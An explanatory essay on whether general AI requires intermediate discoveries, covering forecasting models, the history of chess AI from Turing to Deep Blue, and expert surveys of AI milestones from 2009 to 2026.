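# Are Stepping-Stone Discoveries Needed on the Way to General AI? Arguments and Forecasts from 1950 to 2026

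## What a stepping stone is and how it changes a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers have pursued something like it since the field began in the 1950s, and for nearly as long they have disagreed about what it will take to build. Some think it first requires a series of discoveries about learning, memory or reasoning that nobody has made yet. Others think existing methods will be enough if companies keep enlarging and refining them. Anyone forecasting a date has to take a side, at least tacitly. A forecaster who thinks three big ideas are missing must estimate how long they will take to find, while one who thinks none is missing can mostly extrapolate spending on computer chips.

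A stepping stone is an intermediate discovery or capability that makes a later one possible or much easier. A discovery is a new idea or method, as opposed to more computing power, data or money spent on known methods. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or finishing a software task that takes a skilled person a day. One discovery may lead to many capabilities, and a laboratory may also gain a capability without a new discovery by training a larger version of an existing system.

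### Three claims about what AGI needs

Someone who says that AGI lies at the end of a row of stepping stones may mean any of these:

- The discovery claim: AGI needs new ideas or methods that nobody has found yet.
- The prerequisite claim: AGI needs certain capabilities to come first. A prerequisite is a step without which the later step cannot happen by any route.
- The indicator claim: certain capabilities are useful signs of how near AGI is, whether or not AGI depends on them.

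Any one of these three claims can be true without the other two. Suppose a single learning rule is missing, and a machine trained with it would learn every kind of office work within the same month. The discovery claim would then be true, but no particular capability would have to come before the rest, and progress in today's systems would not show how close anyone is to discovering the rule.

Fast machine arithmetic is an example of something that is only a prerequisite. Training a neural network takes a huge number of multiplications and additions, so machines had to calculate quickly before anyone could build today's kind of AI. Electronic computers could calculate quickly by 1950, but an observer could not tell from watching one whether AGI was twenty or two hundred years away. Fast arithmetic would also be necessary even if AGI required no further discoveries.

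Scores on the Putnam Competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, are an example of an indicator that is neither of these. Hardly any job requires that skill, so an AI system could do most cognitive work without it. But if making models larger raises their contest scores and also makes them better at everything else, the scores track general progress without causing it.

In practice the claims are hard to separate because one capability can be both an indicator and a stepping stone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, advises governments to stop assuming that general AI is far off once AI systems can finish multiweek software projects on their own. This advice treats skill at long software tasks as an indicator. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,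 uses the same skill to estimate when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Many people also expect such an AI to speed up later research, which would make the skill a stepping stone too.

### Where the bar stands

The term AGI is only a few decades old. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, not knowing that Mark Gubrud had already used it. People who use the term have never agreed on what counts as AGI. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AGI is already here, but his test is an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Demis Hassabis,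 head of Google DeepMind, requires every cognitive capability humans have, including the ability to invent a theory such as general relativity. Forecasts can change even when the definition stays the same. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in January 2026 and at about 2030, give or take a year, a few months later.

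Expert surveys use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking some about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

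That 69-year gap is hard to justify. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but thought it might come from the wording, the order of the questions, or respondents picturing physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to think about feasibility. This is plausible, since Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation in the survey as requiring economic deployment.

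A small change in a threshold can shift a forecast as much. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was 25 years until AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid for, but twice as long, 50 years, until it could automate 99%.

The definition of AGI can also determine, unnoticed, which capabilities count as prerequisites. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult and scores AI systems in ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses an adjustable number, p, to control how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. For two domains with scores a and b, this kind of average is ((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p). A hypothetical system with 90%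 for knowledge and 10% for long-term memory would score 50% at p = 1, which gives the ordinary average, and 18% at p = −1. As p falls further, the result approaches 10%, the score of the weakest domain. An ordinary average therefore lets a system make up for almost any gap, while a very low p makes every ability a prerequisite by definition.

One reason to prefer a low p is that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on durable long-term memory. But these dependencies were found in people and may not hold for machines.

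### Reading a forecast

Instead of a single year, a careful forecaster gives a forecast distribution, which is the probability for each year that AGI will have arrived by then. The median is the year when that probability reaches 50%, and a long tail means that substantial probability lies long after the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how easy it is to misread such numbers. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median year of 2050 assumes that this happens, with a quarter of the probability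 before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

A single forecaster who held exactly these numbers would put the chance by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%) and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s.

### How steps combine

Suppose that AGI does need five steps, each taking three years on average. Assume the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of finishing a step in the coming month is the same however long people have worked on it. This assumption suits waiting for an idea better than building a bridge. Assume also that the steps are independent, so how long one takes doesn't affect how long the others take. The date AGI arrives still depends on how the steps are arranged, for example whether they must be done in order or can be worked on at the same time.

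If the stepping stones are in series, work on each can begin only when the one before is complete, so the averages add up to 5 × 3 = 15 years.

If all five discoveries are needed and are pursued in parallel, AGI arrives with the last one. With five searches under way, the first success comes after 3/5 of a year on average. Because exponential waits are memoryless, the next success among the remaining four takes another 3/4 of a year on average. The expected total is 3/5 + 3/4 + 3/3 + 3/2 + 3/1, or about 6.9 years, and the last discovery accounts for three of them.

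If they are alternatives, any one is enough, and the wait ends with the first success: 0.6 years, about seven months.

| Structure | Average wait | Median wait | Chance of AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 15 years | 14.0 years | 24% |
| Parallel, all needed | 6.9 years | 6.1 years | 83% |
| Alternatives, any one enough | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | over 99.9% |

The steps are the same in every row, and only the way they combine differs. That structure also determines how identifying a sixth step changes the forecast. If the steps must be completed in series, a sixth adds three years. If all are needed but can be pursued in parallel, it adds half a year. If any one of them is enough, a sixth shortens the wait from 0.6 to 0.5 years.

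These results depend on both simplifying assumptions. If one cause, such as cheaper computing, drives all five steps so closely that they finish together, the parallel wait falls to three years and the wait for alternatives rises to three, while the series still takes 15. If each completed step instead halves the expected wait for the next, the series takes 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.1875 years, or about 5.8. Some recent short forecasts rely on this kind of acceleration. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, an AI that can take over AI research would soon help to build one that can do all white-collar work.

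Actual forecasts mix the structures. To forecast whole brain emulation, which means running a complete simulated human brain on a computer, one model estimates when there will be enough computing power, a project with enough money, a good enough brain scanner and enough neuroscience to make sense of the scan. All four are necessary, so emulation arrives with the last of them. But emulation is only one route to AGI, and if machine learning gets there first, AGI's arrival won't depend on brain scanning. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the model, doubted that the four requirements are independent, since better scanners would speed up neuroscience.

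Much of the argument over low probabilities for AGI is about whether a forecast should require every step or only one of them. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of being complete by some date, the chance that all five are complete is about 3%, and the chance that at least one is complete is about 97%. A critic of the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* called its reasoning "unnecessarily conjunctive" because it treated steps as jointly necessary when they might not be.

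### Inside and outside views

A forecaster who lists the missing steps and estimates each one is taking what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called an inside view, a judgement based on the particulars of the case. A forecaster taking an outside view sets those particulars aside and looks at how long similar projects have taken. Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who plan from an inside view tend to underestimate how long a project will take, because their plans leave out what they cannot foresee. Similarly, an inside view of AGI can hardly include a step that nobody has thought of.

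Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) relies almost entirely on the outside view. It estimates how likely AGI would seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much labour and computing AI research used each year, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson's central estimate for that person was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with plausible assumptions giving anything from 1% to 18%. The range is wide largely because AGI could be compared either with ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build or with the far rarer inventions that transform work and society.

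Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several goals, met either independently or in sequence. These versions lowered the odds of AGI in the first decades of research but left the figure for 2036 much the same, because the person in isolation doesn't know how many of the goals researchers had already met by 2020. Taking an outside view protects a forecaster from errors in a list of steps, but the forecaster then learns almost nothing from the list even when it is accurate.

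Epoch AI compared Davidson's model with an inside-view forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI needs. Cotra's model had a median of 2052, while Davidson's median was beyond 2100. Epoch AI interpreted the long tail of the outside view as mostly representing futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody yet foresees, whereas the inside view extrapolated inputs that forecasters already understood. On that reading, the gap between the medians largely reflects the dispute over stepping stones.

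Do the steps toward general AI form a series, a set that is all needed at once, or a choice of routes, and could anyone have known beforehand? Researchers have named steps in advance since the 1950s, often with dates, and the earliest famous candidate was chess.

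## 1950 to 1997: chess as a supposed route to general intelligence

Alan Turing closed "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, by asking where work on intelligent machines should start. Turing wrote that many people would choose a very abstract activity such as chess, but that it might be just as good to give a machine the best available sense organs and teach it English. Turing thought researchers should try both. Most of the best-known AI programs of the next twenty years worked on abstract tasks such as playing board games, proving theorems and solving puzzles.

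Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks some of the early optimism came from a belief that solving chess would be nearly the same as solving AI. The main evidence is a 1983 book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. By their account, the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s held that whoever understood great chess playing would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". These scientists thought a few principles governed all intelligent behaviour, so researchers could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work.

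On this view, the stepping stone was a discovery, and a chess victory mattered because it would prove that someone had made it. Nobody thought a machine would need to play chess to practice law. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remarked, with hindsight, that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

### What the optimists forecast

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, made the best-known dated predictions. In a 1957 talk, he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the missing problem-solving power. The next year, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw announced a chess program.

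The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared these forecasts with results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND. He wrote that the chess program had played few recorded games, all of them poor, and that in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus was a harsh critic of the field, but later results also fell short of Simon's forecast. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), published five years after Simon's deadline, Dreyfus conceded that a newer program, MacHack, had beaten him, and rated the best computer as a class C amateur.

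The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good proposed a first step other than chess, but his forecasts were also wrong. The focus on chess therefore cannot explain all of the period's bad dates. In 1962 Good suggested starting with a machine about as bright as a small lizard, which could not play draughts. A machine like a baby would follow at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

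Some famous forecasts were also milder than people remember. Muehlhauser checked the originals and found that Simon's 1960 line about machines doing "any work that a man can do" within twenty years came with a passage on the jobs people would keep. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other plain errors, such as giving Turing's first name as Ronald. Dreyfus had cited the article as evidence of the field's optimism.

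In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser found that few experts treated it as a medium-term prospect after about 1973.

### The first-step fallacy

Simon could have been thirty years too early in his forecast about chess and still right that chess led to general intelligence. Dreyfus argued that chess was the wrong route, which is a separate objection from the error in timing.

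The argument grew out of machine translation. In the 1950s researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that translated text word by word, and many thought a working translator was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field, wrote that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard. He later generalized the point in a talk to AI researchers, saying that going from not being able to do something to doing it a little is a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well.

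Dreyfus thought this too generous, because it still assumes that the first step goes in the right direction. Researchers can call something a first step only if they have some reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. Without such a reason, the steps might even lead away from it. The 1965 report had already argued that, by the standard some AI researchers used, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flying to the moon.

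But slow progress looks the same in both cases. Dreyfus acknowledged this, comparing a spacecraft that gains speed ever more slowly as it nears the speed of light with a tree-climber who has reached the top. Telling them apart requires examining the method, which Dreyfus did for chess. A player thinking aloud tends to begin with a remark like "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended" and only then goes through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and programs could only count out. Evaluating a position was also difficult, since whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the board, including whether other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus expected a program either to cut these definitions short and play crudely or to define danger in a circle.

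Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, replied in 1968 with an essay that the website Daily Papert reproduces as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert argued that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist, and that Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was muddled. Papert was right about chess, where crude definitions turned out to be good enough once a machine could search far enough ahead.

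The wider argument about routes to general intelligence does not depend on that mistake. Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers but concluded, with fifty years of hindsight, that Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the objection in 2021 in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The first fallacy she lists is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive narrow result counts as progress toward general intelligence. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, identifies common sense as the recurring obstacle to such progress.

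### McCarthy and the 1.7 Einsteins

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", came to hold nearly the opposite of the chess view. He thought human-level AI needed new basic ideas that further successes with existing programs would not supply. He may have been more optimistic at first. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

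People often quote McCarthy as saying that AI needs 1.7 Einsteins, but the rest of the quote varies. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates it to 1978, gives no source, and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. The earliest version Muehlhauser could find is in a 1977 article, where McCarthy said progress required "conceptual breakthroughs" and added, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. McCarthy thought it would take five to 500 years.

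The remark is a joke about false precision, but it also describes a discovery followed by a moderately large engineering project. Its absurdly wide range is roughly what such a view implies. If the wait for a breakthrough follows the exponential pattern described in the previous section, with an average of 147 years, there is a 93% chance that it lasts between five and 500 years, although McCarthy did no such calculation.

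McCarthy (1998), in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, tried to describe in more detail the tasks that remained whatever method researchers chose. In a fuller paper, *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he attributed Newell and Simon's over-optimism to too narrow a view of the problem. Their General Problem Solver treated all problem solving as turning one expression into another by permitted operations. This approach suits what McCarthy called a bounded situation, such as chess, where a person has decided in advance which facts matter.

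Ordinary life is different. McCarthy's illustration was a physics exam that asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses air pressure at the top and bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. Nobody can list beforehand all the knowledge needed to grade such answers. To cope, McCarthy thought, AI would need solutions to these problems:

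- Common sense knowledge: how to represent what people know about the world, especially the effects of actions.
- Adequate languages: ways to express what a person or robot can actually find out.
- Elaboration tolerance: adding a new fact to a description without starting again.
- Nonmonotonic reasoning: drawing conclusions that later information may overturn.
- Contexts: reasoning about the setting in which a statement holds, and stepping outside it.
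- Introspection: examining one's own mental states.
- Action: a uniform treatment of puzzles such as how to avoid stating everything that an event leaves unchanged.

McCarthy also thought that the largest qualitative gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules of thumb that make a search manageable, and that the speed of computers disguised this gap.

The list was a better guide to what AI would have to do than to how researchers would achieve it. Most of its items are capabilities that McCarthy expected to come from discoveries in logic. Today's language models can revise their conclusions when given a new fact during a conversation, but they learned to do this by training on text, without the extended logics McCarthy was working on.

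Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer to anticipating modern methods. In a 1961 discussion, he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which many components together performed each function and no single component did an easily described job. That is a fair description of a modern neural network. Yet in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

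### How Deep Blue won

On 11 May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ over six games. Simon's forecast had come true thirty years late. Specialists also underestimated progress. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told an AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

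Deep Blue won mainly by searching through possible continuations. From the position on the board, it built a tree of the legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each branch, then worked backwards to score each available move, assuming that each side would always choose its best move.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve moves ahead, six by each player, would mean examining 35¹² positions, more than three billion billion. Deep Blue could examine roughly 200 million a second, and at that speed the search would take over 500 years. But once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. With this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, the number falls to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, if the program happens to try the best moves first. Deep Blue could examine that many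 in less than 20 seconds. Real programs don't always try the best moves first, but Deep Blue still searched about twelve moves ahead in the minutes it had for a move, and it followed forcing sequences such as checks and captures much further.

The speed came from 480 chips that IBM had designed to generate and score chess positions. Each score was based on about 8,000 features of the position, such as the safety of the king, and the engineers set most of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters. The engineers also loaded a library of opening moves.

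Kasparov's nerves also helped Deep Blue. He resigned the second game in a position that analysis later showed to be a draw. His technical adviser, Frederic Friedel, told the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that Kasparov had assumed a computer playing so well must have calculated everything. The match was close enough for this to matter, but computers soon improved beyond that point. Kasparov later wrote that a smartphone chess app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

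Almost nothing in Deep Blue was useful for other tasks. Its chips and its 8,000 features for evaluating positions were specific to chess. Its search method was general, but it works only where a program can list the possible actions, predict exactly what each will do and score the results, which is possible in few jobs. Minsky complained in 1997 that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The best counterargument in that article comes from Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved checkers in 2007. He credited game programming with showing how much brute-force search could do with little specialised knowledge, and similar methods proved useful in bioinformatics and optimisation.

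Dreyfus told the NewsHour that chess was an isolated domain whose conquest had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in everyday life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts, saying Dreyfus had once been sure that no machine could play chess. Dreyfus replied that his 1965 report had only described the state of the art. The report did not say that machine chess was impossible, but it went well beyond describing the state of the art. It put chess among activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent" and said that a heuristic program might meet limits of principle. Still, the two had similar views of what the match meant. Dennett called chess programming an offshoot of the most interesting work in AI, largely for Dreyfus's reasons, and preferred to talk about Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT.

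### Moravec's paradox

Dennett's interest in a robot reflects an idea from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The proposed explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are intricate and we use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and seems hard to us mostly because we are not very good at it.

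Early AI programs could solve some intelligence-test problems before robots could move around reliably. In 1963 Thomas Evans finished a program that, according to Dreyfus, solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests about as well as an average tenth grader. Several years later the Stanford robot Shakey, the subject of the *Life* article, could barely get down a straight corridor. Even Simon had expected something similar. In 1960 he listed work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, among the jobs people would keep.

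As a forecast, the paradox concerns only the order in which machines acquire skills. It does not imply that a machine must see and walk before it can reason, or that the skills of a one-year-old will arrive together. Image recognition improved rapidly in the 2010s, when researchers trained neural networks on large collections of labelled photographs, but robots did not become dexterous at the same pace. Moravec derived his own dates for human-level machines separately, by extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

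### Fruit-fly races

The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds fast. McCarthy liked the comparison but thought the field had failed to use chess that way. McCarthy (1989) noted that the program Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster using millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did. McCarthy complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business. In a remark quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match* (2010), he compared this to geneticists after 1910 giving up their science to breed flies for racing. McCarthy's review *AI as Sport* (1997) described Deep Blue's victory as the end of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event.

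Chess did eventually help researchers test a more general learning method. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and the same method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. Arthur Samuel of IBM had taught a checkers program partly through self-play in the 1950s, so the idea was available while chess engineers were mostly tuning their evaluations by hand. AlphaZero still needed exact rules and a clear winner, but its method carried over to other games, while Deep Blue's evaluation could not.

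Deep Blue shows that engineers can reach a famous milestone with methods that are of little use beyond it, though not that all milestones are like this, since a later program reached the same one with methods that also worked for other games. Knowing only that a computer had beaten the world champion would therefore tell a forecaster little about how far away general intelligence was. The method the computer used was more informative, but nobody in 1957 could have inferred it from the forecast.

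## 2009 to 2026: expert surveys that dated the milestones, and which dates held

Simon's 1957 forecasts were one researcher's guesses about a few milestones. Since 2009, other researchers have asked groups of AI experts when they expect AI to reach particular milestones, eventually dozens in a single survey. AI has now reached enough of them that we can check the forecasts. Some of the surveys also include questions on whether progress comes from new ideas or from more resources, which is close to the dispute over stepping stones.

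### The surveys

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported one of the first of these surveys in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* In March 2009 they questioned only 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general AI directly. They asked when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grader (aged eight or nine), do Nobel-quality science and become superhuman.

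For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them to date only one target, a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, but also asked which research approaches would contribute most to reaching it.

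The main series began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Besides HLMI, the survey covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent dated only a few, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 forecasts. Respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

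In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated much of the 2016 survey for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked instead when somebody would achieve each milestone and make it public, which is easier to check. AI Impacts, a research group that had helped run the 2016 survey, reran it in 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tripled the number of publication venues and added seven tasks. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* only in October 2025.

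The three surveys in the main series use the same method to turn answers into dates. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to become that likely. The others receive three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached by each. Analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and average everyone's probabilities for every year. The forecast date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

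| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Milestones | 50% chance of the general target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | not known | 4 | 2040 (Turing test) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | none | 2040 (most professions) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 32 | 2061 (every task) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524, of which 296 usable | 20% | 22 | 2060 (over 90% of paid tasks) |
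| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 32 | 2060 (every task) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 39 | 2047 (every task) |

### Disagreement over the order

In a survey at the AGI-09 conference, the median respondent gave even odds that AI would reach a third-grade level by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality science by 2045. Respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, except that all thought superhuman AI would not come first. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass as a person. Another thought progress in language processing might let AI pass third-grade exams early, without being as intelligent as a child.

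Later results have supported both remarks. Language models passed school exams while still failing at things most children can do. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% when they had not.

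That result does not show whether the AGI-09 milestone has been met. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, when participants asked about the test, the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour version, since chatbots might trick their way through a five-minute one. Respondents who did not ask may have pictured anything from small talk to a thorough examination.

### New ideas or more resources

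The people surveyed at the AGI-09 conference leaned heavily towards the view that AGI needed new discoveries. Goertzel and colleagues asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year, and the forecasts moved by only a few years. (Because of a typo, some respondents considered $1 billion instead.) Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and several expected that much money to slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators. The respondents would have gained from the money, which makes their doubts more credible. But they were picturing grants and crash programmes, whereas companies now spend several times $100 billion a year on AI, mostly on data centres and chips.

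Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any number of approaches from a list. Cognitive science led with 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience with 42.0% each. Artificial neural networks received 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Neural networks trained on large datasets with fast hardware later produced most of the next decade's advances, and the experts had ranked all three in the upper half of the list, though none first. Almost a third, 32.5%, chose methods that were "currently completely unknown".

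That figure is a poor measure of belief in missing discoveries, because the same person could tick both neural networks and unknown methods. Anyone who thinks AGI awaits an unknown method should, other things equal, expect it later, yet Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the methods people ticked and the dates they gave. Some respondents evidently ticked without much care, since about 30 chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim" but only seven ticked "never" for the year with a 50% chance of success. Müller and Bostrom had included the list partly to get people thinking before they named a date, and attached little significance to the particular options.

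The most direct evidence comes from a question in all three surveys of the main series. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. The question asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if one thing had been different, such as half as many researchers, half the funding, or half the effort on training data. For algorithms, the change was half as much progress, or "conceptual insights being half as frequent". For hardware, the cost of computing fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the question, and the median answers were as follows.

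| What the respondent imagined | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Computing costs fall about half as far (on a log scale) | 50% | 60% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 50% | 50% |

The median answers credited neither discoveries nor scaling with nearly all progress. Either view would have produced a very high figure for one input, algorithms or computing, and low figures for the rest. In 2016, fewer insights and slower hardware tied for the largest estimated loss of progress, and in 2022 hardware was slightly ahead. By 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, hardware still had the largest estimated effect, while algorithms and researcher effort had the smallest. Even then, the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, which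 Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

So respondents' views of the recent past shifted somewhat towards resources in the years when companies were training ever larger language models. But the 2016 medians came from only 59 to 71 people per item, and the items describe changes of different sizes. If hardware becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20, a laboratory can buy only a quarter as much computing at the end of the decade, while half the funding only halves its budget.

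If the 2016 losses were independent, a field with all five handicaps would keep 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 of its progress, or about 6%. That is implausibly low, partly because respondents counted some of the same loss twice, since funding pays for researchers and computers. The 2023 survey also had suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% and 100%, which Grace and colleagues thought might mean that some people had misunderstood the question.

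A larger limitation is that the question covers only the previous ten years. Someone could believe that computing drove progress in those years and that the next step needs an idea nobody has had. "Algorithmic progress" also includes many small improvements that few people would call discoveries.

### Scoring the 2016 dates

The 2016 milestone forecasts are old enough to check. The table adds each median, in years, to 2016 and rounds the result, as Grace and colleagues did. They asked when each task would become feasible, which may have been before the first public result. A forecast that looks a year or two late may therefore have been even later.

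| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | What happened | Did its place in the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | July 2019 | Yes, first in both |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots still slower in 2025 | No, most of the list overtook it |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Partly, in 2019 | Unclear |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | Roughly, though Atari and Python came sooner |
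| Write simple Python algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | Yes |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | March 2020 | No, it came second |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | About 2023 | Yes |
| Write a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Unclear | Too early to say |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | In effect, April 2026 | No, just behind the Putnam |
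| Beat the best Go players after as few games as they have played | 2034 | No clear result | No, harder mathematics came first |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam Competition | 2050 | Late 2025 | No, ahead of running and Go |
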